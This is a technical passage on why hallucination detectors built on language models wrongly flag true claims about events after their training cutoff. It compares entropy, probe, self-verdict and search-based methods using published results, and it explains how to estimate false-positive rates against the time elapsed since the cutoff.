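A model asked to name PayPal's chief executive can repeat the old answer, which keeps entropy low. It has no old answer to repeat when asked who won a tournament held after the cutoff. It may name several likely winners, and the resulting high entropy would make the detector flag the true answer. It may also refuse all ten times, and then the refusals form one cluster and the true answer passes. An entropy detector's FPR could therefore differ greatly between replaced facts and new events, so auditors should report the two separately.

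Clustering mistakes can also produce false positives. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model correctly answered 1 October 1998. Some of its further answers gave the full date and others only the year. The software put these in separate clusters, which made the entropy high, and so it flagged a correct answer as a hallucination. News claims often contain exact dates, so the control claims should contain them too.

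### When every sample gives the same answer

Yang and colleagues argue that outdated training data make a model highly confident, with "almost no inconsistencies" among its answers. They base this on two examples described earlier, the hockey league and the band, and don't measure how often it happens. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that semantic entropy is unsuited to detecting consistent errors learned from training data.

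Pawar and colleagues measured how often wrong answers agree with one another, using four models and seven datasets, with ten answers per question in most tests. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had all their answers in one cluster. The share was lowest on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, and highest on summaries of synthetic financial texts with easily confused names. Semantic entropy was 0 for these single-cluster questions, so no threshold could have separated the errors from confident correct answers.

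The 99% may partly reflect how the software formed clusters. It grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations and did not test whether they implied each other. On the financial summaries, GPT-5.4's standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A related measure that preserves degrees of similarity reached 0.75 on the same data, so the answers differed in ways the clusters did not capture. A loose clustering rule could also merge "Lores is the CEO of PayPal" with "Chriss is the CEO of PayPal", which differ only in the name.

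Token probabilities helped detect some of these errors. In the single-cluster cases, the typical hallucination had higher token uncertainty than the typical correct answer on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinations had lower uncertainty than the median correct answer.

Li and colleagues used a stricter criterion, identical output in all ten samples, and found a smaller share. About 12% of Llama-3-8B's hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, met it. They then fine-tuned the model to vary its answers more, and the best version raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on that set from 0.705 to 0.759. When facts have changed, this fine-tuning could raise the FPR along with the detection rate. More varied answers to the PayPal question would have higher entropy, which would make the detector more likely to flag both Chriss and Lores.

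#### The closest test on changed facts

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested facts that had changed after training. They put 3,511 questions about who held a position in a given year to six open models with training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. The questions covered heads of government, team coaches, and chairs and owners of organisations. They took the dates when each person held the position from Wikidata.

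When a model named a former holder of a position, its entropy was often low. A threshold at the 80th percentile missed 55% of these outdated answers (37% to 72%, depending on the model). Models were more confident in about 31% of them than in the median correct answer. Still, the outdated answers had a higher mean entropy than the correct ones (1.99 against 1.12). Yang and colleagues' description therefore fits many outdated answers but is too strong as a general rule.

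Elbadry and colleagues also measured how well each score separated changed facts from unchanged ones, using only questions about years after the cutoff. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.54 and token probability 0.52. Elbadry and colleagues rightly describe this as a failure to detect outdated knowledge.

The same result is mildly encouraging, however, for the FPR of an entropy detector. The detector computes entropy for each question, so a true new answer would receive the same score as the model's outdated one. Questions about changed facts scored higher than questions about unchanged facts only 54% of the time, which implies that newness would add little to the detector's FPR on positions like these. The inference doesn't extend to token probability, because the experiment scored the models' own answers and a true new name would have a different probability. The comparison also excludes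 any effect of asking about an unfamiliar year, since both groups of questions share it.

### The model's own estimate that an answer is true

Another method, called *P*(True), uses a model to assess an answer. Farquhar and colleagues describe a prompt that contains some worked examples, the main answer, and alternative answers the model generated. The detector flags the main answer if the model gives a low probability to "True" as the next token.

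A model with mid-2025 training data would probably brainstorm only alternatives that name Chriss. The old association would supply the answers that compete with the Lores claim and also guide the final estimate for that claim. The Chriss claim would match its alternatives and probably receive a high estimate.

Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of task and model, in which *P*(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698, against 0.790 for semantic entropy. *P*(True) seemed to improve with model size, and they suggest it may become more competitive with very capable models. But a larger model trained on the same documents would still have no information about Lores's appointment. It might be better at allowing for the possibility that the chief executive had changed. An audit could test this by comparing models of different sizes with the same training cutoff.

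### Classifiers trained on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A detector can read these numbers even when the written answer shows no doubt. The simplest kind is a *linear probe*:

score = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** and *b* are values the developer fits to labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The SAPLMA detector uses a small neural network instead of the linear formula and is trained on true and false statements. Semantic entropy probes predict semantic entropy from the activations, which avoids generating many answers.

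It is hard to predict how the classifier will treat a new true claim because that depends on what it has learned. If it has learned to recognise claims that the training data support, it will probably flag Lores and pass Chriss. If it has picked up a pattern in the wording, it could flag or pass either one.

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that detector performance depends heavily on wording and task type. They trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, then tested them on SQuAD. The table gives each detector's AUROC with Llama-2-7B.

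| Detector | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP, which tracks the use of supplied text | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression (a linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |

All five detectors fell to about the level of guessing. RAGTruth's mix of tasks partly explains this. When Llama-2-7B had to turn structured data into prose, 86% of its responses contained hallucinations, a far higher share than in the other tasks. A rule that flagged every response of this type and no others reached an AUROC of 0.71 without checking any facts.

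These results concern a change of dataset, and the hallucinations were mostly departures from a supplied document, so they don't show how a claim's recency affects detection. But recent claims also tend to differ from a classifier's training examples, so a classifier with a good published score may still have a high false positive rate on news.

#### A probe for changed facts

In tests by Elbadry and colleagues, existing classifiers recognised changed facts only slightly better than chance, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5. SAPLMA averaged 0.53 and semantic entropy probes averaged 0.57. A new linear probe, which the researchers trained on examples labelled "changed" and "unchanged", averaged 0.89.

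The researchers' first version scored even higher because it could use the year in the question. Facts that have changed since training are more common in questions about later years, so a probe can score well by picking up on the date. When the researchers restricted both training and testing to years after the cutoff, the AUROC fell by 0.07 on average. An audit has the same problem if all its new claims contain "2026" and all its controls contain "2023".

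Elbadry and colleagues also asked two models the same questions about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs. The probe gave the model with the earlier cutoff the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. They conclude that the probe measures the state of a model's knowledge. The result may also have a simpler explanation, that the probe combines a sign that the year is later than the training data with a sign that the holder of this kind of position changes often. In either case, the probe indicates that the model's answer may be outdated, but not whether a new claim is true. A detector could use that warning to withhold a verdict.

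Kim and colleagues, however, found activations more informative than written output about confident errors that persisted no matter how the question was rephrased. Such persistence suggests that the model lacks the knowledge. Their finding need not conflict with the near-chance results above, because Elbadry and colleagues looked for facts that had changed rather than for wrong answers.

These studies use the word *confabulation* in three senses. Kim and colleagues mean an error that persists through rephrasing. Farquhar and colleagues mean an arbitrary error that changes from one sample to the next. Elbadry and colleagues mean a name that is not on the list of past and present holders. An outdated answer that the model gives every time is a confabulation only in the first sense.

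### Asking the model for a verdict

The most direct method is to ask a model whether a claim is true. When Yang and colleagues tried this on their 300 passages, ChatGPT accepted all of them and Llama-2-7B flagged only one, which was false. Both models therefore had an FPR of 0%, but ChatGPT detected none of the false passages and Llama-2-7B detected 1%.

Recent news can produce the opposite pattern. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), four models judged genuine recent news passages one at a time and called 46% of them fabricated, with rates from 20% to 68% by model. On single claims about changed facts, most of qwen3-8b's errors also appear to have been rejections of true statements. Without control claims, nobody can tell how much of such a rate is due to the claims being new.

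A model may have a high detection rate on invented news without having information about the real events. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a test with false claims about events after a model's cutoff, such as the 2024 Paris Olympics. For each claim, the model gave a verdict and chose one of four reasons for it. The table covers the 240 false claims kept from an original 800.

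| Reason the model chose | Claims |
|---|---|
| General knowledge sufficient to refute the claim | 122 (51%) |
| No reliable basis | 108 (45%) |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 9 (4%) |
| Specific facts from training | 1 (0.4%) |

One example of general knowledge is that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips. A model can reject that claim without having read about the latest meeting. (The reasons are the model's own account, which may not match how it reached the verdict.)

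The same habit would make detectors more likely to flag true news that seemed unlikely before it happened. The capture of Nicolás Maduro and the appointment of HP's former chief executive to run PayPal are obvious candidates. An auditor can test this by applying the plausibility check for invented claims to the true ones as well, then comparing the FPR for likely and unlikely news.

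## How the false-positive rate changes with time since the cutoff

One might expect a closed-book detector's FPR to stay low for claims older than the training cutoff and jump for newer ones. An auditor can test this by plotting the FPR against the claim gap, which is the time from the cutoff to the date the claim became true. The same claim has different gaps for models with different cutoffs. For example, the claim that Enrique Lores runs PayPal became true 13 days after GPT-5.6 Luna's cutoff, but about eight months after the cutoff of a model whose training data end in mid-2025.

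Auditors have to research the claim's date themselves. Many developers publish a cutoff date, but it is often a poor starting point for measuring the time elapsed.

### Where a model's knowledge fades

A model's *effective cutoff* is the date at which tests show its knowledge fading. To find it, *LLMLagBench* uses 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. The researchers chose questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the reference answer.

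An algorithm called PELT then looks for dates at which the average score shifts. In its usual form, it divides the timeline into segments so that this total is as small as possible:

Σ (score − average of its segment)² + penalty × number of breaks

Adding a break always improves the fit, but the algorithm keeps it only if the improvement exceeds the penalty. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it found two breaks:

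| Period | Average score (0 to 2) | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% |
| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 matches the second break well, but it doesn't show that the model answers questions about 2024 less well than questions about 2022. Because of this difference, a detector built on the model could flag more true claims from 2024 than from 2022, even though both years come before the cutoff.

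The paper suggests that such partial cutoffs may correspond to separate phases of training. That may be right for some models, but at least 13 of the 35 models tested, from nine developers, have a break in February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same month. The questions may have become harder around then, or the developers may have relied on the same web archive.

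The last break is easier to interpret, and it often differs from the stated date:

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model reports | Last measured break |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | May 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | January 2025 |
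| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Asking the model for its cutoff is unreliable, since GPT-OSS-120B's answer is almost three years too early by its developer's account. Measured dates can also be too early, because a refusal lowers the score as much as a wrong answer does. A model that has learned to decline questions about recent events can therefore show a break before its training data end.

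The differences between stated and measured cutoffs are large enough to change an audit's result. For a detector built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a claim that became true on 1 January 2025 has a gap of about zero from the stated cutoff but more than six months from the measured one. An auditor should calculate the gaps from both dates and check whether the conclusion holds for each. A short test with dated questions on the audit's subject also helps, because a model may have more recent information about football than about tax law.

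### Real papers that models call invented

The most direct measurement of the FPR on recent true claims comes from *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), which tested software that checks whether a paper's references are real. This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who re-evaluated 14 detection methods.

Each test item is an entry from a reference list, with a title, authors, a conference, a year and sometimes an identifier. It amounts to a claim that these people published a paper with this title at this conference in this year. Twelve language models, all with the same prompt, used what they had learned in training to label every entry "valid", "hallucinated" or "uncertain". Kim and colleagues left the uncertain verdicts out of the rates.

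The real entries come from DBLP, a public bibliography of computer science. The older set has 513 real entries, nearly all from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, and 606 false ones. The recent set has 300 real entries from 2024 and 2025 and 148 false ones. The researchers made most of the false entries by altering real references or having a language model invent new ones. The errors range from placeholder author names to a title that is one word off.

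The table gives the FPR on real papers, with the models in order of the cutoff that the paper lists.

| Model | Listed cutoff | FPR, 2021–2023 papers | FPR, 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | 62.3% | 85.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 or earlier | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | October 2024 or earlier | 70.2% | 75.9% |
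| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | June 2025 or earlier | 55.1% | 88.7% |
| Mistral Large | Mid-2025 or earlier | 25.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 or earlier | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2025 or earlier | 7.2% | 7.3% |

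The false-positive rate was higher on recent papers than on older ones for ten of the twelve models, often steeply so. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged one in ten of the older papers and six in ten of the recent ones. GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of the recent papers, but it also flagged 41.1% of the older ones, so the cutoff is not the main reason for its high rate.

The models also flagged more of the false entries when these were recent. GPT-5.1's detection rate rose from 83.7% to 95.8%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 61.4% to 93.9%. But both models were more likely to flag any recent entry, real or false, and were worse at telling the two apart. The gap between the detection rate and the FPR, which measures how well a model separates false entries from real ones, shrank from 43 points to 20 for GPT-5.1 and from 47 to 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap grew from 65 points to 70.

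A later cutoff doesn't reliably prevent the rise. Qwen3-235B's listed cutoff is five months later than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, yet Qwen3-235B flagged 80.9% of the recent papers and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 25.0%. The two Gemini models share a listed cutoff but differ by more than 34 percentage points. Kim and colleagues conclude that differences in training, such as how a developer teaches a model to handle doubt, matter more than the cutoff date. Their conclusion fits the table, but the experiment did not vary the training.

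The flat results for the two Anthropic models need a small correction, because 22 of the 513 older real entries are in fact preprints from February 2026, which the researchers included as a probe of recency. If Claude Opus 4.7 flagged all 22, its FPR on the papers from 2021 to 2023 would be about 3%, and the 7.3% on recent papers would be a real increase. If it flagged none of them, the correction is negligible. (Both Anthropic rates come from a single round of testing in May 2026, because the models behind the same names gave different results by September.)

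These results are about machine-learning papers, so the 75.9% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.1 would reject true news about companies or elections. A typical conference paper is mentioned far less in training data than a new chief executive of a large company. Older training data also contain no conflicting answer about who wrote the paper, whereas they do contain the name of PayPal's previous chief executive.

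### Splitting the recent papers by year

The recent set contains 161 real papers from 2024 and 139 from 2025. Kim and colleagues report results for each year separately for two OpenAI models whose cutoffs are about 11 months apart.

| Model and listed cutoff | 2021–2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, September 2024 | 41.1% | 56.2% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.4, 31 August 2025 | 22.8% | 28.0% | 56.8% |

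GPT-5.1 flagged all but one of the real 2025 papers on which it gave a verdict. The paper treats everything from 2024 as later than this model's cutoff, although it lists that cutoff as September 2024. Four of the six conferences in the recent set (AAAI, ICLR, CVPR and ICML) had met by the end of July 2024. The 56.2% rate therefore averages over papers from before and after the cutoff, and the rate for papers new to the model may well be higher.

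GPT-5.4's results for 2025 have the opposite problem, because the same four conferences met before 31 August 2025. ECCV did not take place that year, and only NeurIPS came later. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 2025 conferences predate the cutoff. Unless most of the sample came from NeurIPS, GPT-5.4's FPR doubled on papers that its training data could have included.

The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro separately, and the results support the same conclusion. Its cutoff is at least as late as those of the two Anthropic models, so most or all of the papers predate the cutoff. The model still flagged 29% of the 2024 papers and 45% of the 2025 papers.

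One likely reason is that text about a paper accumulates for years, as other researchers cite it, summarise it and argue with it. Little of this text is in the training data of a model trained a few months after publication. The model's knowledge would then decline gradually over the last year before the cutoff instead of ending abruptly at the cutoff. Preprints have the opposite effect, because many papers are online for months before the conference, and a gap measured from the conference date overstates how new they are.

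The year printed in each entry might also cause false positives. A model that treats 2024 as the present might reject any reference dated 2025 as impossible. This is plausible because "future date" is one of the 14 kinds of error in the test. Running the same entries without the year would show how much of the 99.3% depends on the year.

### Separating recency from obscurity

Recent papers are usually also obscure. A detector may flag a true claim about one because the training data ended too early, or because the data would have contained little about the paper anyway. Testing a single model cannot separate these causes. Its cutoff is fixed, so later claims always fall further past it, and the effect of time since the cutoff is mixed with the effects of anything else that changes over time.

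Comparing how two models with different cutoffs judge the same claims can help separate the effect of recency from that of obscurity. For example, a paper from November 2024 is newer than GPT-5.1's cutoff and older than GPT-5.4's, but its subject, title and fame are the same for both models. If GPT-5.1 flags many such papers and GPT-5.4 passes them, obscurity alone can't explain the flags.

The models may differ in other ways, though, and here they do. GPT-5.1 flagged 18.3 points more of the 2021–2023 papers than GPT-5.4, although both models' training data could cover those years. It is simply the stricter model. The older papers measure that difference in strictness, which the auditor can subtract from the difference on recent ones:

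| Papers | GPT-5.1's FPR minus GPT-5.4's | Left after subtracting 18.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | 18.3 points | 0 |
| 2024 | 28.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 2025 | 42.5 points | 24.2 points |

About two thirds of the difference on 2024 papers therefore appears on old papers too. Kim and colleagues attribute the falls of 28 and 42 points to the later cutoff, which overstates its effect. The remaining 24 points on 2025 papers are still good evidence that missing data raise the FPR. That figure may be too low, since GPT-5.1 was already close to 100% and had little room to go higher.

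The subtraction assumes that extra strictness adds the same number of points in every year, which nobody has checked. A cleaner comparison would be to train the same model twice, on data with different end dates, as Liška and colleagues did for StreamingQA.

### Whether a low rate comes from memory

Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 7.3% of the recent papers. It may be good at withholding judgement about unfamiliar references, or it may have seen these papers in training. If it had seen them, it may wrongly flag a larger share of next month's papers, which it cannot have seen.

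Kim and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart with a recall probe on 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025. They gave a model only the title and year and asked for the authors and the conference. They counted a paper as recalled if the authors' last names overlapped enough with the true list:

overlap = names in both lists ÷ distinct names in either list

The threshold was 0.5. For a paper with four authors, a model that names three of them and one wrong person scores 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 and passes. A model that names two of them and two wrong people scores 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 and fails. The model judged the full reference as usual in a separate request.

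| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers recalled | 0% | 10% | 29% |
| Papers flagged | 92% | 24% | 13% |
| Verdict "uncertain" | 0% | 23% | 1% |
| Recalled papers accepted | – | 87% | 91% |
| Unrecalled papers accepted | 8% | 50% | 84% |

Opus 4.7 accepted 84% of the papers it couldn't recall and 91% of those it could, so it wasn't accepting papers only because it remembered them. The difference was much larger for Sonnet 4.6, partly because it answered "uncertain" for about a quarter of the papers it couldn't recall. GPT-5.1 recalled none of the papers and flagged nearly all of them.

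Opus 4.7 caught 71.6% of the false entries in the recent set, so it doesn't accept every reference. But some false entries are easy to catch without knowing the literature, such as a reference whose authors have placeholder names. As with news, plausible inventions are harder to catch. The detection rate on wholly invented papers with plausible titles would show whether the model achieves its low FPR by accepting plausible references it can't recall, and so misses these inventions.

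The probe also understates memory, because listing a paper's authors from its title is harder than recognising a complete reference. Some of the "unrecalled" papers were probably in the training data and still familiar to the model. Kim and colleagues make the same point and add that a proper separation would need real papers that the model provably never saw.

The recent set contains few true claims with a positive gap for Opus 4.7, because the model's cutoff may be as late as October 2025, after every conference in the set except NeurIPS 2025. The 7.3% is therefore weak evidence of how often the model flags such claims. It does show that the model rarely flags papers from the two years before its cutoff, unlike GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

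#### Asking the model what it has to go on

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* uses a different approach that also works for news. It sorts its false claims about events after the cutoff by the model's stated basis for each verdict, which was mainly general knowledge or no reliable basis.

GPT-4o-mini, answering as a simulated American adult, rated how believable each claim was on a scale from 1 to 7. When it had reported general knowledge of a false claim's topic, it rated true claims 1.27 points above the false ones. The difference fell to 0.28 points when it had reported no basis, which means a detector in that position is close to guessing.

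The published groups divide the false claims, but an audit of false positives should apply the same check to the true ones. The FPR on true claims for which a model reports no basis would show how often it flags true news it has no information about. Because models report their own cutoffs badly, an auditor should verify a sample of the reported reasons by asking the model directly about the facts.

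### A sudden break or a gradual decline

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, looked for an abrupt change at the cutoff and found none. Their test, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between two versions of a clinical guideline. One option matches the current version, one matches an older version, two are plausible but wrong, and one is "I don't know". The current versions date from 2008 to 2026.

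When the researchers grouped the questions by the year of the current guideline, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. They suggest that newer medical knowledge appears less often in training data, whereas other texts have cited older guidelines for years. This would also explain why GPT-5.4 flagged so many papers from the months before its cutoff.

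The test measured answers, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate. It could also miss a break at the cutoff for two reasons. Committees usually recommend a treatment after years of published trials, so the knowledge may be in the training data long before the guideline exists. Also, a model with a cutoff in late 2024 has only a couple of years of later guidelines to test.

The false-positive rate may not follow the same curve for every kind of claim. For legal rules it may rise suddenly, because they change on a set day. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who objected to a notice of termination had to do so in writing with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, all the questions about such amendments concern changes after the cutoff, so the models' poor results without sources cannot show whether their performance declined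 suddenly.

#### Models that did better after their cutoffs

One large study appears to contradict all this. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, gave five models 61,514 claims that professional fact-checkers had rated, in 30 languages, dating from 2007 to 2024. The models answered "true", "false" or "no verdict". Three of the four models with a known cutoff were more accurate on claims made after it, and the fourth hardly changed:

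| Model | Cutoff | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 66.05% | 79.75% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 72.57% | 80.45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 63.33% | 68.55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | About 55% | About 55% |

Saju and colleagues offer several explanations. A claim made after the cutoff may concern an event from before it. OpenAI may have tuned its models on later data. The models may also judge claims by style, such as formality or level of detail, which works equally well in any year.

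To address the first explanation, the researchers collected 3,033 newer claims and picked out those about events after each model's cutoff. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 74.6% of these and GPT-4o on 83.5%, close to their accuracy on the other new claims. But GPT-4o had become more selective, giving a verdict on only 917 of its 1,970 claims about later events, so it may have skipped the hard ones.

None of these figures is an FPR, and the mix of true and false claims could produce the whole improvement. Fact-checkers spend much of their time on claims that turn out to be false, and the study counts "partly false" and "misleading" as false too. If the share of false claims rose over the years, a model that tends to answer "false" would become more accurate without knowing anything new. The following numbers are invented:

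| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are false | 60% | 90% |
| Detection rate | 85% | 85% |
| FPR | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 71% | 78.5% |

The model's accuracy rises by more than seven points while its false-positive rate (FPR) goes from 50% to 80%. Saju and colleagues don't report how many true and false claims fall in each period, so their results are compatible with a rising, falling or unchanged FPR.

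The source of the claims also changed. Claims up to 2020 come from a dataset called X-Fact, and later ones come from a feed of fact-checks from many organisations. This change almost coincides with GPT-3.5 Turbo's cutoff in September 2021, so differences in fact-checkers, languages and topics might explain some of the model's gain of nearly 14 points.

The study's statistical model of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors has the same problem, because it pools true and false claims. In the model, the odds of a correct verdict rise by 9.8% with each later year, even after adjustment for language and for whether a claim reads as fact or opinion. Fitting the model to the true claims alone would come much closer to what an audit needs.

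### Estimating the curve

An auditor with a few hundred dated true claims should first sort them into bins, such as more than a year before the cutoff, the last year before it, the first six months after it, and later. By calculating the FPR in each bin, the auditor can see the shape of the curve without assuming one. Each bin needs enough claims for a precise estimate. With 100 claims in a bin and an FPR near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 10 points in each direction, and halving that takes 400 claims.

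Bins can't allow for the fact that recent claims may also be more obscure or concern other topics. A logistic model can. If *p* is the probability that the detector flags a true claim, then:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × gap + *c* × prominence + a term for the topic

The left side is the logarithm of the *odds*, the chance of a flag divided by the chance of a pass. When the gap is measured in months, each extra year multiplies the odds by e^(12*b*) for claims with the same topic and prominence.

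GPT-5.4's results give a simple example without the extra terms. The published rates imply these counts:

| Real papers | Flagged | Passed | Odds of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 45 | 116 | 45 ÷ 116 = 0.39 |
| 2025 | 79 | 60 | 79 ÷ 60 = 1.32 |

The odds ratio is 1.32 ÷ 0.39, or about 3.4, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 5.5. The FPR itself doubled, from 28.0% to 56.8%, so the model was about twice as likely to flag a 2025 paper, not 3.4 times as likely. If the two groups are a year apart on average, *b* is ln 3.4 ÷ 12, or about 0.10 per month. Extending the line by another year gives odds of about 4.5 and an FPR of 82% for papers from 2026. This prediction needs testing because the line may not stay straight.

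Odds are useful for comparing models because an FPR can't exceed 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's FPR rose by 20 percentage points and GPT-5.1's by 35, but Gemini's odds increased more, by a factor of 6.3 compared with 4.5, because its FPR started at 5%. Which model changed more depends on the scale, so an audit should report the plain rates next to any odds ratio.

Prominence is hard to measure because citations and page views accumulate with age. A raw count makes new claims look obscure, and controlling for it can hide the effect the auditor is looking for. The auditor can avoid this by measuring prominence at a fixed age, for example by counting the news articles published in the first week after each event.

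To test for a sudden break, the auditor adds a term that is 0 before the cutoff and 1 after it, and another that lets the slope change at that point. A clear jump would show up in the first term. The auditor should then refit the model with the effective cutoff as zero, since a jump can look like a slope if the model places it at the wrong date.

With several detectors and the same claims, the model can include a separate term for every claim, which accounts for obscurity completely, and one for every detector, which accounts for strictness. But because the gap is the claim's date minus the detector's cutoff, these terms absorb any straight-line effect of the gap, and *b* can no longer be estimated. A jump or a change of slope at the cutoff can still be estimated, because it affects the same claim differently from one detector to the next. The verdicts on one claim are also related, so if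 twelve detectors judge 300 papers, the margin of error should come from resampling the 300 papers, not the 3,600 verdicts.

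## Detectors that search or read documents

An evidence-based detector can read about an appointment made after its model's training cutoff, so it should in principle handle new true claims well, but each of the several steps between the claim and the verdict can fail. The table shows these steps for the claim that Enrique Lores is the CEO of PayPal.

| Step | What the detector does | How it could still flag the true claim |
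|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the claim into search terms | It searches for "PayPal CEO Alex Chriss" |
| Index | Looks up the terms in a search engine or database | The index doesn't yet include the news |
| Retrieved text | Receives links with short extracts, called *snippets* | Old pages about Chriss rank above newer ones |
| Comparison | Compares the claim with the text | It reads only an old snippet, or treats finding nothing as a mismatch |
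| Verdict | Flags, passes or abstains | The old association in the model's weights outweighs the article |

### What the search returns

A query that repeats a claim tends to find pages that agree with it. When Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna about the outdated Chriss claim, it searched PayPal's own site for "Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership". Repeating the true claim in a query would help too, because a search for Lores should find news of his appointment. A neutral query such as "PayPal CEO" is more likely to return pages from earlier years.

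The index may also lag behind events. Kim and colleagues, who built the HALLMARK test of reference checkers, say that three large databases of scholarly papers (Semantic Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex) take weeks to months to add new preprints. The preprint server arXiv lists its own papers immediately but doesn't cover the versions that conferences publish. The paper gives no measurements of the delay, so an auditor can't use it to decide how long to wait before treating a missing record as suspicious.

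A lookup can also fail outright. During the same study, Semantic Scholar rejected every request that used the researchers' access key. Software that records such an error as "no record found" can wrongly flag a true claim as a hallucination.

A search engine may rank the right page too low even if its index is complete. Walters and colleagues used Brave Search to build a list of ten results for each of 223 changed facts. In 62 lists (28%), the page they used as ground truth was missing, so they inserted it. Other results often contained the current value anyway. The table shows how often at least one snippet contained the current or the old value before they inserted any pages.

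| Subject | Current value in a snippet | Old value in a snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 91% | 53% |
| Finance | 90% | 44% |
| Athletes' clubs | 72% | 70% |
| Company officers (13 facts) | 69% | 62% |
| Cancer-risk classifications (8 facts) | 50% | 13% |
| Drug labels | 8% | 0% |

A detector that reads only snippets would find the old club about as often as the new one. For drug labels, it would usually find neither the old information nor the new, and whether it flagged the claim would depend on how it treats missing evidence.

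### Seven configurations with the same search results

Walters and colleagues gave six models the same lists of ten search results, and tested one of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. A model could open a listed page or search within it, but a new query returned the same ten results. Because the correct page was always on the list, the test mostly measures how models use evidence rather than whether they can find it.

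The claim checks pair true statements with outdated ones, so flagging everything would score about 50%. The accuracies below leave out abstentions.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Searches with no page opened, all tasks | Highest possible FPR with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.6% | 89.6% | 9.9% | 22% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.6% | 93.8% | 13.4% | 15% |
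| gpt-oss-120b | 51.0% | 93.1% | 2.6% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.1% | 92.4% | 7.9% | 16% |
| gemma-4-31b | 45.7% | 77.2% | 64.6% | 63% |
| gemma-4-31b, with reasoning | 47.6% | 77.5% | 56.5% | 56% |
| qwen3-8b | 58.4% | 85.4% | 76.0% | 39% |

Search improved accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points and led the models to answer more often. GLM-5.3-Flash gave 194 verdicts without search and 385 with it, so its two accuracy figures cover different sets of claims.

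The paper doesn't report how often the models rejected true claims, but its totals limit the possible rate, as the last column shows. With search, Luna gave 432 verdicts, 45 of them wrong. No more than 223 can concern outdated claims, so at least 209 concern true ones. The FPR would be at most 45 ÷ 209, or 22%, if every error was a rejected true claim, and zero if every error was an accepted outdated claim. For the Gemma model without reasoning, the possible range is too wide to be useful.

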